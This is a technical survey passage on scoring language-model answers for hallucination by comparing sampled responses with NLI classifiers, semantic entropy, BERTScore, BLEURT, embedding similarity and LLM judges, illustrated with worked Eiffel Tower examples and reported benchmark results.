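$$P(\text{contradict}) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_c}}$$

which is the same as $p_c/(p_e+p_c)$. They run it in one direction only, with the sampled passage as premise and the sentence under test as hypothesis, and average the results over the samples. They note that the formula keeps the score between 0 and 1, but the ordinary contradiction probability already lies in that range.

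Leaving out neutral can turn a small contradiction probability into a high contradiction score. With the fifth sample as the premise, the probabilities are 0.04 for entailment, 0.78 for neutral and 0.18 for contradiction. The formula gives 0.18/0.22, or 0.82, so a pair that the classifier rates as mostly neutral counts as a probable contradiction. If the other four pairs have the same probabilities in both directions, the whole example scores 0.626 on the confidence scale, lower than with NCP or entailment.

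*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes kernel language entropy, a relative of semantic entropy, as giving a pair 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction in each direction. A scorer should penalise neutral if it mostly marks evasive or irrelevant answers, but NCP's tolerance of neutral is an advantage if it mostly marks equivalent answers that the classifier failed to recognise as equivalent.

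### BSDetector's observed consistency

Chen and Mueller did not rely on NCP alone. They warn that contradiction probabilities can be unreliable for single-word answers, which are probably scarce in the NLI model's training data. BSDetector therefore mixes the NLI score for each sample with an exact match:

$$o_j = 0.8\,(1-p_j) + 0.2\,\mathbb{1}[y=\tilde{y}_j]$$

The average of $o_j$ over the samples is the "observed consistency". For the Eiffel Tower answers it is 0.8 × 0.776 + 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.66. The exact-match term helps most when answers are single letters or numbers. With ordinary sentences it penalizes rewording, since even a perfect paraphrase scores at most 0.8. BSDetector's final score gives observed consistency a weight of 0.7 and the language model's assessment of its own answer a weight of 0.3.

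Chen and Mueller tested this design against other similarity measures. Jaccard similarity divides what two answers have in common by everything that appears in either. The embedding method turns each answer into a vector and compares the vectors' directions. The table gives AUROC.

| Question set | Jaccard | Embedding | NLI without exact match | NLI with exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.892 | 0.951 |
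| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 0.917 | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.927 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.857 | 0.849 | 0.727 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.794 | 0.817 |

Adding exact match to NLI helped on every dataset. But on CSQA, a multiple-choice test, simple overlap beat BSDetector's own measure by 0.088. This fits the warning about very short answers, and a weight of 0.2 on exact matching was evidently too small to correct for them. On TriviaQA, where a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, NLI did much better than both alternatives.

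### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy uses the same kind of classifier to sort answers into groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), who introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty*, treat two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. The algorithm compares each answer with the first member of each existing group and starts a new group if the answer is equivalent to none of them.

In the running example there are six answers, counting the original. Four say 1889 and form one group. "1887" forms another. The vague answer also stands alone, because 1889 entails the late nineteenth century but not the reverse. The groups hold 4, 1 and 1 answers. The entropy of this distribution is

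$$\mathrm{SE} = -\left(\tfrac{4}{6}\ln\tfrac{4}{6} + \tfrac{1}{6}\ln\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{6}\ln\tfrac{1}{6}\right) \approx 0.868$$

Bouchard and Chauhan turn this into a confidence score, normalised semantic negentropy, by dividing by the largest possible value and subtracting from one:

$$\mathrm{NSN} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{SE}}{\ln(m+1)} = 1 - \frac{0.868}{1.792} \approx 0.52$$

The score would be the same if "It opened in 1887" had been the original response and one of the "1889" answers a sample, since the six answers would form the same groups. But NCP would fall to about 0.21, because four of the five samples would contradict the original.

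This version counts the answers in each group, while Kuhn and colleagues' original version weights the groups by token probabilities. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) found that the two performed similarly. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the wording alone.

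Small samples tend to miss some of the answers a model could give, so entropy computed by counting comes out too low on average, and confidence too high. McCabe and colleagues compared entropies from 10 samples with estimates from 100 and proposed a correction based on methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. For Gemma-3-12B on the biomedical set BioASQ, whose questions can have up to 15 reference answers, the correction cut the mean squared error from 1.79 to 0.69. On HotpotQA, where questions have one answer, it cut the error from 0.09 to 0.06.

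### Where the classifier breaks

"1889." and "1887." contradict each other only as answers to the same question, because neither is a statement on its own. Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question in front of each answer before passing the pair to the classifier, as does *Generating with Confidence* (2023). The NCP formulas of BSDetector and uqlm use only the answers.

Adding the question seems to help, though perhaps not much. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) trained a comparison model with and without the question, and including it raised average AUROC from 0.742 to 0.759. McCabe and colleagues left the question out of their NLI comparisons, and their groupings still matched a human's about as well as those of GPT-4o-mini, which did receive the question. The benefit may be small partly because a question followed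 by an answer is unlike anything in MNLI. A simple precaution is to ask the model for a short but complete sentence, so that each answer makes sense on its own.

**Long inputs.** A longer answer is more likely to contain a detail that the other answer lacks, and one such detail is enough to prevent entailment. Software may also truncate long texts before the classifier receives them. In some of its runs, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* limited each pair of answers to 100 tokens in total. If two answers differed only after the cutoff, the classifier would receive identical texts. Scorers for long texts usually split them into claims or sentences first.

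Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The reference answer was 1998. Some of the model's answers gave only the year, and others gave 1 October 1998. The classifier correctly put these into separate groups, because a year does not entail a day, but strict entailment was the wrong test when the exact day did not matter. As a result, semantic entropy wrongly flagged a correct answer. NCP should handle this case well, since the two dates are compatible. It is more vulnerable to the opposite error, where the classifier misses a changed digit in two otherwise identical sentences.

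The people who wrote the contradicting sentences for MNLI often used words such as "not" and "never", so a classifier trained on these pairs may learn to treat such words as a sign of contradiction. "It opened in 1889" and "It did not open until 1889" give the same year, but the "not" in the second might raise the contradiction probability. This weakness in NCP is plausible but unmeasured, because the audits of NLI models inside uncertainty scorers don't report a separate error rate for negation.

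**Unfamiliar text.** *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) used a prompted language model to compare continuations of unfinished sentences, because NLI classifiers are not trained on such fragments. High sampling temperatures cause a similar problem. At a temperature of 1.5, Kuhn and colleagues found that many answers were meaningless strings of words taken from the passage in the prompt, and the classifier judged equivalence correctly only 61% of the time.

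### Measured error rates

On ordinary short answers, NLI models do much better than that. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 examples by hand from each of two question sets and found that their DeBERTa model judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.3% on CoQA, which asks about a given passage. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that a larger DeBERTa model was 94% accurate, using Claude 4.5 to assess the groups of answers and humans to check Claude's assessments. Most of the errors involved refusals, where two wordy ways of saying "I don't know" ended up in different groups.

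McCabe and colleagues report somewhat lower figures for a newer but smaller classifier based on DeBERTaV3. They used 131 questions with several acceptable answers each, such as a request to name a continent, and a human grouped GPT-4o-mini's responses by meaning. The classifier's groupings matched the human's on 85% of pairs where the responses had several meanings, and on 89% where they all had the same meaning.

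To find harder cases, Hoche and colleagues took 1,000 questions that a model had answered correctly several times and paired each question's shortest correct answer with its longest. The average entailment probability over both directions was only 0.29. They also paired 1,000 correct sentences with their bare reference answers, such as "The capital of France is Paris" with "Paris", and the average was 0.27.

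The 0.29 is low partly because of how entailment is defined. One pair compares "Charles Darwin" with a sentence that names Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species* and adds that he published it in 1859. The sentence entails the short answer, but the short answer does not entail the date, so a perfect classifier would find entailment in only one direction and average about 0.5. The gap between 0.29 and 0.5 looks like classifier error.

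These results matter more for entailment and semantic entropy than for NCP. Suppose the classifier gave the third Eiffel Tower sample, "1889.", an entailment probability of 0.27 instead of 0.98, with the difference going to neutral. The entailment score would fall from 0.682 to 0.54. Semantic entropy would put "1889." in its own group, which would reduce the negentropy from 0.52 to 0.31. NCP would stay at 0.776 because the contradiction probability would not change.

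It is less certain that the lost probability goes to neutral, because Hoche and colleagues report only entailment. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026), which used small language models as NLI judges for steps in mathematical reasoning, offers some support. Most of the judges' mistakes on real model outputs were false "neutral" labels, while their "contradiction" labels were usually right. That study used different judges and a different kind of text, and it treated GPT-4.1's labels as the truth. Still, if DeBERTa makes the same kind of mistakes, counting neutral as agreement protects NCP from many of them. However, it also makes NCP accept answers that really are unrelated.

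*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when a scorer groups answers, splitting equivalent ones creates false disagreement and lowers confidence, while merging different ones hides disagreement and raises confidence. A single accuracy figure of 94% does not show which error is more common. Merging is the more serious error when the scorer is used to catch hallucinations, because it lets wrong answers through.

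### Replacing the classifier

The simplest replacement is a better NLI model. SelfCheckGPT already used a DeBERTa-v3 model in 2023, and *Revisiting NLI* uses one trained for a wide range of classification tasks. General language models can also judge contradiction when prompted. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) tested 13 models on MNLI items and chose Gemma-4-31B-it as its NLI judge. The test covered only items on which at least 80% of human annotators agreed, so it shows little about borderline pairs like "the late nineteenth century" and "1889". Smaller models can be accurate too. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 92.2% on a mathematical NLI test, against 83.3% for the basic version.

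*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) groups answers by their distance in embedding space instead of by NLI labels, and reports only a limited loss of performance compared with NLI. However, general-purpose embeddings have a serious weakness, because a scorer using them could mistake a set of conflicting guesses for agreement. Hoche and colleagues had a language model change the key fact in 1,000 correct answers, for example by replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace, and keep the rest of the sentence. The true and false versions had an average similarity of 0.91 on a scale where 1 means identical.

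To solve this, Hoche and colleagues trained an embedding model for the task. They sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 questions and had another language model mark them right or wrong against a reference. From the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one, they built sets of two right answers and one wrong answer to the same question. Training pulled the right answers together and pushed the wrong one away. Because all three answers concern the same topic, the model had to distinguish right from wrong by the fact on which they differ. After training, the average similarity of the altered pairs fell from 0.91 to 0.45, while the short and long correct answers had an average similarity of 0.80.

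The researchers then replaced the NLI classifier in semantic entropy with this model and tested it on six language and vision-language models, with three question sets for each. Average AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.726. The new model was also faster, because it processes each answer once instead of every pair. Comparing 20 answers took 0.03 seconds, down from 1.18.

The size of the gain varied a great deal, as these AUROC figures for the text-only question sets show.

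| Question set | Semantic entropy with NLI | Semantic entropy with the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.674 | 0.725 |
| TriviaQA | 0.577 | 0.840 |
| WebQuestions | 0.488 | 0.719 |

The TriviaQA result with NLI is surprisingly poor, given that Kuhn and colleagues reported about 0.83 for semantic entropy on the same question set in 2023. The two studies used different language models, but the form of the answers is probably an important reason for the gap. Kuhn and colleagues' prompt contained ten examples with answers a few words long, which encouraged the model to reply just as briefly. Hoche and colleagues deliberately set no limit on length or format, so the classifier had to compare fragments with full sentences. Asking for answers in a uniform format might therefore provide much of the benefit of a new comparison model more easily.

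Hoche and colleagues argue that the comparison step limits these methods more than the formula applied afterwards does. Researchers have mostly worked on the other steps. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of the field, describes several methods derived from semantic entropy that keep its NLI grouping but change how they sample answers or calculate the score. The trained model improved results in 120 of 126 combinations of scorer, language model and question set, which is good evidence for the argument, although NCP was not among the scorers. The model produces a single similarity number with no separate value for neutral, so an NCP built on it would no longer distinguish a vague answer from a partial disagreement.

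## BERTScore and BLEURT as measures of agreement

BERTScore and BLEURT each return a single number for how similar two answers are, without classifying whether one entails or contradicts the other. Replacing the human reference with a sampled response makes the task harder in one respect. Translation metrics are mostly used to separate good renderings of a sentence from clumsy ones, while hallucination scoring requires detecting when two fluent, similarly worded answers give different facts.

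### How BERTScore matches tokens

Older word embeddings gave each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, so "bank" had one embedding for both rivers and money. A contextual embedding also reflects the surrounding words. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) took the contextual embeddings for *BERTScore* from BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words, and from several related models. For English, they chose RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer successor to BERT. Each layer produces its own embeddings, and they used the layer that worked best on a separate set of translations.

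BERTScore compares two tokens by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The table shows invented similarities for the original response "It opened in 1889" (rows) and the sample "It opened in 1887" (columns). It treats each year as one token and omits the full stop.

| | It | opened | in | 1887 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
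| It | **0.99** | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| opened | 0.84 | **0.98** | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| in | 0.86 | 0.87 | **0.98** | 0.88 |
| 1889 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | **0.93** |

The two years have similar embeddings because they are the same kind of word in the same position. Even the similarity between "It" and "It" is slightly below 1, because each embedding also reflects the year at the end of its sentence.

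Each token is then paired with its closest counterpart in the other text, even if another token has already claimed that counterpart. Zhang and colleagues call this greedy matching. With $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$, scaled to length one, the precision, recall and F1 are

$$P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y}\max_{t' \in \tilde{y}} e_t \cdot e_{t'}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{|\tilde{y}|}\sum_{t' \in \tilde{y}}\max_{t \in y} e_t \cdot e_{t'}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

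Precision measures how well the sample covers the tokens of the original response, and recall measures how well the original covers the tokens of the sample. In the example, precision is the average of the highest value in each row, (0.99 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.93)/4, or 0.97. Recall, the average of the highest value in each column, is also 0.97, so F1 is 0.97 too.

Even if "1889" and "1887" had a similarity of zero, greedy matching would pair each with "in" at 0.88, and the score would still be about 0.96. An error has even less effect in a longer sentence. In a sentence of forty tokens, one wrong token with a similarity of 0.93 would lower the score by only about 0.002 if every other token matched perfectly.

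BERTScore has an optional remedy, which is to give rare words more weight. For a token $w$ and a collection of $M$ reference sentences $x^{(i)}$, the weight is the inverse document frequency:

$$\mathrm{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[w \in x^{(i)}]\right)$$

Suppose the weights are 0.5 each for "It" and "in", 2 for "opened" and 6 for the year. The weighted precision is about 0.95. It could not fall below 0.93, the similarity of the years, whatever the weights.

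Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore's ranking of translation systems with human judgments. For six of the seven languages that the systems translated into English, weighting changed the correlation by at most 0.006. For Turkish, with only five systems to compare, weighting raised the correlation from 0.499 to 0.826.

A consistency scorer would also need a suitable collection of sentences to calculate the weights from. The samples for a single question are a poor choice because a token that appears in all of them has a weight of $-\log 1$, which is zero before smoothing. If the year 1889 appeared in every sample, it would count for almost nothing. The BERTScore formula in Bouchard and Chauhan does not weight tokens.

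### From token matches to a confidence score

Bouchard and Chauhan take the average F1 between the original response and each of the samples:

$$\mathrm{BertConf}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} F(y, \tilde{y}_j)$$

These are illustrative values for the Eiffel Tower answers, where the original response is "It opened in 1889."

| Sampled response | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|
| It opened in 1889. | 1.00 |
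| The tower opened to the public in 1889. | 0.95 |
| 1889. | 0.94 |
| It opened in 1887. | 0.97 |
| It opened in the late nineteenth century. | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.952 |

The confidence score is 0.952, although one of the five samples contradicts the original. That sample scores higher than the two correct answers that are worded differently, because it shares more words with the original.

A model that is guessing might always reply "It opened in" followed by a year. If one of its five samples repeats the original year and the other four score 0.97, the average is 0.976, so the guess gets a higher confidence score than the true answer above. If both models used the same fixed wording, the true answer would score higher, because a model that always repeated 1889 would score 1.00. BERTScore is therefore most likely to fail when differences in wording between samples affect the score more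 than a wrong fact does.

SelfCheckGPT uses BERTScore differently. For a sentence $r$ from the original passage, it looks through all the sentences $s_{jk}$ in sampled passage $j$ and keeps only the best match. The hallucination score is

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_k F(r, s_{jk})$$

Without the "one minus", this is a confidence score. Taking the maximum means that a sentence about someone's birth isn't penalized for differing from one about her career. But a false sentence gets a good score if each sample contains just one sentence like it, and "She was born in 1950" will closely resemble "She was born in 1962". On the passages Manakul and colleagues tested, the BERTScore version did worse than their NLI and prompted versions.

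### The compressed range

In principle BERTScore runs from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues saw scores in a much narrower band, possibly because of the way these models arrange their embeddings. Even unrelated sentences can score well above zero. To make the numbers easier to read, they paired random sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and averaged BERTScore over a million such pairs for each language and embedding model. This average is the baseline, $b$. The rescaled score is

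$$\hat{F} = \frac{F-b}{1-b}$$

If the baseline is 0.85, rescaling changes the true answer's score from 0.952 to 0.68 and the guess's from 0.976 to 0.84. This spreads the scores out but keeps their order, so AUROC stays the same.

The narrow band of BERTScore values matters a great deal for thresholds. Bouchard and Chauhan measured how accuracy changed when they kept only answers scoring above a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 0.9. An unrescaled BERTScore of 0.952 passes every one of these thresholds. With a baseline of 0.85, a threshold of 0.5 on the rescaled score corresponds to 0.925 on the original scale, which the Eiffel Tower answers and the guess both pass.

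The baseline used to rescale BERTScore comes from sentences on unrelated subjects. Two conflicting answers to the same question share a subject and often most of their words, so they score well above that baseline, and the useful part of the scale is narrow even after rescaling. An operator should set the threshold using labelled answers to similar questions, and set it again after changing the embedding model.

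### How BLEURT learns from human ratings

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, trained a model to predict the rating that a person would give. BERT processes the reference and the candidate together and produces one vector, $v$, for the pair. A linear layer converts the vector into a rating:

$$\hat{y} = Wv + b$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted rating, and training fits $W$ and $b$ and also adjusts BERT itself. BERTScore embeds each text separately and then applies a fixed matching rule. BLEURT instead processes the texts together, so it could learn that a changed year matters more than a changed adverb, if its training data reflect this.

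Human ratings were scarce. The main source was WMT, an annual machine translation event whose organisers ask people to rate translations. For their test on the 2017 ratings, Sellam and colleagues had only 5,360 earlier ratings to train on. They therefore added a stage of training on about 6.5 million synthetic sentence pairs, which they made by altering 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia.

To alter a passage, the researchers hid up to 15 tokens and had BERT fill the gaps, which gives a fluent sentence that may mean something else. They also translated passages into a second language and back into English, which usually gives a paraphrase but occasionally introduces a translation error. They then deleted random words from about 30% of the results to prepare BLEURT for broken or incomplete text.

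Nobody had rated these pairs, so the training used nine signals that a computer could calculate.

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BLEU and ROUGE | Word sequences that the texts share |
| BERTScore | Precision, recall and F1 from token matching |
| Back-translation likelihood (four signals) | How probable it is that one text is a round-trip translation of the other, through French or German |
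| Entailment | Probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction from a BERT classifier trained on MNLI |
| Back-translation flag | Whether the altered text came from back-translation or gap filling |

Gap filling could easily turn "It opened in 1889" into "It opened in 1887". That pair would have a high BERTScore, and also a high contradiction score if the NLI classifier detected the changed year. BLEURT learns to predict both signals, so it acquires some of the NLI model's ability to detect contradictions, and presumably some of its mistakes. When Sellam and colleagues tested the signals separately, BERTScore, entailment and back-translation likelihood improved the final metric, while BLEU and ROUGE made it worse.

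In the last stage of training, the model learned to predict the WMT ratings. The table shows how well several metrics agreed with human ratings of translations into English, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Metric | WMT 2017 | WMT 2018 | WMT 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, computed by sentence | 0.324 | 0.228 | 0.227 |
| BERTScore with RoBERTa | 0.580 | 0.329 | 0.320 |
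| BLEURT without synthetic pairs | 0.598 | 0.345 | 0.332 |
| BLEURT | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.338 |

The synthetic pairs helped most in 2017, when there were the fewest human ratings. Every metric has lower figures for the later years, partly because the ratings were noisier.

Success at rating translations may not carry over to checking facts. WMT asked raters how well a translation expressed the meaning of the reference, but their ratings also reflected fluency, according to Google Research, which maintains BLEURT. Nearly all answers sampled from a current language model are fluent, so the part of the score that reflects fluency does little to identify false ones.

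Sellam and colleagues found that every metric agreed less with human raters when the test contained only the better translations, which are harder to tell apart. Comparing sampled answers probably resembles this harder test, since the answers are all well written and may differ in only one detail.

Most people now use the BLEURT-20 version, which Google Research has recommended since October 2021. It came from *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (Pu, Chung and colleagues, 2021), which replaced BERT with RemBERT, a model with 579 million parameters trained on 104 languages. BLEURT-20's training data included about 430,000 human-rated pairs from WMT and about 160,000 synthetic pairs, some of which were "perfect" examples where the candidate was identical to the reference.

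### Scores outside 0 to 1, and the order of the texts

On BLEURT-20's scale, 0 corresponds to random output and 1 to a perfect match. Training pushes scores towards this range, but the linear layer that produces them has no upper or lower limit, so an exact copy can score slightly above 1. Bouchard and Chauhan report that BLEURT-20's scores fall only slightly outside the range. A scorer can set scores above 1 to 1 and scores below 0 to 0 with very little loss of information.

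Older versions of BLEURT use a different scale. They imitate human ratings that WMT had standardised for each rater, so negative scores are normal, according to the documentation copied in *bleurt zh*. In *wrong output*, a forum thread that ceyda started, one of these versions gave 1.01 when comparing "this is a test" with itself and −1.37 when "test" was replaced with "boat". At least in this case, BLEURT penalised a single changed word far more heavily than BERTScore would. The example also shows why a threshold chosen for one version is useless for another.

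BERTScore's F1 is the same whichever text is the reference, because switching the texts only swaps precision and recall. BLEURT's score can change, because its training gave the reference and the candidate different roles. *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) compared translations with deliberately altered versions of themselves. BLEURT gave significantly lower scores when the altered version was the reference than when it was the candidate.

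In a consistency check, neither text is a trusted reference. Bouchard and Chauhan nevertheless compute BLEURT in one direction only:

$$\mathrm{BLEURTConf}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{BLEURT}(y, \tilde{y}_j)$$

A badly worded sample used as the reference could therefore lower the score of a good original response. Averaging the scores from both directions, as NCP does, would make the result independent of the order but double the number of comparisons.

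### Why uqlm dropped BLEURT

Bouchard and Chauhan's 2025 paper includes BLEURT among its black-box scorers. The scorer list for the November 2026 version of their package, uqlm, still includes BERTScore and cosine similarity but not BLEURT. According to CVS Health's *Release Notes* (2026), version 0.2.0 removed BLEURT on 25 July 2025, and code that specifies it now produces an error. The same release added support for Python 3.13, which is incompatible with BLEURT. The notes give no other reason for the removal and mention no problem with BLEURT's accuracy. Researchers can presumably still run BLEURT on its own in an older version of Python.

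Speed is another drawback. On Pu and colleagues' test machine, a smaller 12-layer version of their model compared 86 pairs of texts per second with a graphics processor and 4.8 without one. The full model was two and a half to three times slower, so without a graphics processor it would take about three seconds to compare an original response with five samples.

Bouchard and Chauhan advise against BLEURT, BERTScore and NLI scorers when users need a fast reply. Some of BERTScore's delay came from uqlm's own code, which rechecked the computer's hardware every time it calculated a score. CVS Health reports that fixing this in August 2025 made BERTScore about 43 times faster.

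### Tests with deliberate errors

A metric's correlation with human ratings does not show which errors it misses. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, looked for such errors by damaging good texts. For translation, they scored one human translation against another, then introduced an error into the first and scored it again. A metric failed the test if its average score did not fall. They tested BERTScore on translations and summaries, and BLEURT only on translations.

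Both metrics passed most of the tests, including the one in which He and colleagues negated some of the sentences. Their list of failures does not include BLEURT. However, a metric can pass a test by lowering its score only from 0.95 to 0.94. BLEU also passed every translation test, although it agrees with human raters much less well. A hallucination scorer has to meet a stricter standard, because a contradiction must lower its score more than an ordinary change of wording does, and the researchers did not test for that.

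BERTScore failed a test in which He et al. cut words from the end of a summary, because its F1 did not go down. Recall fell, since less of the reference had a match, but precision rose. He et al. suggest that different summaries of the same article overlap more at the beginning than at the end, so cutting the end removes the tokens with the weakest matches. All the metrics passed the same test on single translated sentences, where the text and its reference were nearly identical before the cut. He et al. recommend giving recall more weight than precision, or reporting both.

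That advice suits summaries, where missing information is a fault, but it may be wrong for hallucination detection. If an answer leaves out a detail on which the samples disagree, its confidence score should rise. It matters more whether the samples support everything in the original response, and precision comes closer to measuring this. Another weakness of recall is that it did not fall when He and colleagues submitted a copy of the source article in place of a summary. A long text contains a reasonable match for almost any token, so a rambling original response could score well on recall whatever the samples contained.

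*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) introduced NegBLEURT, a version of BLEURT with extra training on negated sentences. NegBLEURT clearly did better than BLEURT when a test sentence had its meaning reversed. It did about as well on other kinds of damage, and was just as insensitive to swapped words. The contradiction signal in BLEURT's original training was evidently not enough to make it reliable on negation.

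Swapping two names can reverse who did what, as in "Alice hired Bob" and "Bob hired Alice". BERTScore's greedy matching can pair each word with the same word in the other sentence, so the score falls only to the extent that the contextual embeddings reflect each name's role. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but do not always mean the same thing, and found it more robust than other metrics. Many of those metrics only count shared words, so this result does not show that BERTScore handles such pairs well.

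The evidence on BLEURT and word order is mixed. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compared the change in each metric's score with the penalty human experts would give. By this test, BLEURT handled jumbled words well and BERTScore did not. Jumbled words usually spoil the grammar, which BLEURT learned to penalise from ratings that partly reflected fluency, so it may still fail to penalise a swap that leaves the sentence grammatical. The paper also found that most metrics failed to detect when a description generated from data lost a named entity or gained random extra text. When the answer to a question is a name, the named entity is the most important part of the text.

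BERTScore gave little penalty for changing digits to words, such as "30" to "thirty", while BLEURT penalized the change more. A small penalty is appropriate because the value is the same. But BERTScore's penalty is small because the embeddings of related numbers are close together, so it could also give a high score when "1887" replaces "1889". The tests described here do not measure how often that happens with sampled answers, and it probably depends on the embedding model and the length of the sentence.

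### What similarity scores do well

These metrics can still be useful despite their weaknesses, because a confidence score only has to rank true answers above false ones most of the time. When a model lacks the relevant information, its samples often differ by more than one word. Asked for a biography of an obscure person, it may invent a different birthplace, career and list of awards in each sample. BERTScore reflects all these differences, which may explain why it does comparatively well on long biographies even though it is poor at detecting a single wrong date.

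Both metrics also avoid the problems of requiring entailment, such as putting "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups. A similarity score has no strict cutoff, so the extra detail lowers it only a little. Two lists that share three of five professions also get partial credit. However, a similarity score cannot distinguish missing detail from conflict, and may be 0.95 for both.

A main reason for developing BERTScore was to recognize paraphrases. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because it depends on shared words. BERTScore uses contextual embeddings, which can match "foreign" with "imported" and "people" with "consumers". This makes it much better than exact matching for comparing freely worded answers.

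Language coverage is another advantage. The usual NLI model is trained on English sentence pairs, whereas BERTScore needs only a model trained on ordinary text. BERT was already available for 104 languages when Zhang and colleagues published BERTScore. Google Research has tested BLEURT-20 in 13 languages. For a question in Tamil or Polish, either metric may be more practical than an English NLI model.

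BERTScore and NLI models also work best with different answer formats. Short complete sentences help an NLI model, but the words they share raise BERTScore even when the facts differ. If the prompt asks for the year alone, "1889" and "1887" have no other words in common to raise the score. But exact matching works well on answers that short and takes almost no compute.

### Cosine similarity of whole answers

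A simpler method represents each answer with a single embedding instead of one for each token. A model called a sentence transformer produces the embedding, $V(y)$, and the scorer averages the cosine similarity between the original response and the samples. Bouchard and Chauhan convert this to a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{NCS}(y) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(V(y),V(\tilde{y}_j)\big)\right)$$

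This takes less computation than BERTScore's token-by-token matching, but the conversion compresses the range again. Answers to the same question rarely have a negative similarity, so most scores fall in the upper half of the scale. On this scale, a general-purpose embedding model gives an average similarity of 0.955 between the true and altered answers that Hoche and colleagues compared.

The same pairs average 0.725 with the model that Hoche and colleagues trained for the task. Training can also reduce the problem with negation. NegMPNet, a sentence-embedding model from the team that made NegBLEURT, handled negated sentences much better than the model it was built on. Since January 2026, uqlm has let users choose embedding models from outside the sentence-transformers collection, so they can try a specialised model without changing the rest of the scorer.

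## Language models as judges of whether two answers agree

A similarity score cannot distinguish a missing detail from a conflict, and an NLI classifier can only apply the three labels it learned in training. An operator can tell a large language model which differences between two answers matter. The large model also judges agreement between long texts, mathematics and code better than the smaller models do. However, it costs more to run, and its verdicts depend on the choice of model and the wording of the prompt.

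### A yes-or-no question

The prompted version of SelfCheckGPT gives the judge a sampled passage as context and one sentence from the original response. It then asks, "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" Manakul and colleagues score "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. With GPT-3 as the judge, 98% of replies were a plain yes or no. If $x_{ij}$ is the result for sentence $i$ and sample $j$, the hallucination score is the average over the $m$ samples:

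$$S(i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} x_{ij}$$

Subtracting this number from one gives a confidence score. In the Eiffel Tower example, a strict judge would answer no to both "1887" and the vague "late nineteenth century", which gives a score of 0.6. A lenient judge would answer no only to "1887", which gives 0.8.

The judge checks whether each sample supports a fact, so a sample that doesn't mention the fact counts against it, whereas non-contradiction probability counts such omissions as agreement. Requiring support makes the judge better at catching invented details, which the answering model is unlikely to invent twice, but it also gives a low score to true, minor details that most samples leave out.

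### The SelfCheckGPT experiment

No standard dataset for this task existed in 2023, so Manakul and colleagues made one. They started from WikiBio, a collection of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, and picked 238 subjects at random from the longest fifth to avoid very obscure ones. GPT-3 wrote a Wikipedia-style passage about each subject at temperature zero and 20 more at temperature 1.0. People labelled the 1,908 sentences in the temperature-zero passages, marking 39.9% as major errors (the whole sentence was invented), 33.1% as minor errors and 27.0% as accurate.

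Two people labelled the same 201 sentences. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.595 with three labels and 0.748 when both kinds of error counted as one. When they disagreed, the researchers kept the worse label, so the dataset may slightly overstate how often GPT-3 was wrong.

The table compares the prompted judge, ChatGPT, with the other methods. The first three columns give AUC-PR multiplied by 100. The second column covers a harder task, finding major errors in passages that were not entirely invented. The last column gives the correlation between a passage's average score and its average human label.

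| Method | False sentences | Major errors, harder task | True sentences | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 | – |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities | 83.21 | 38.89 | 53.97 | 0.570 |
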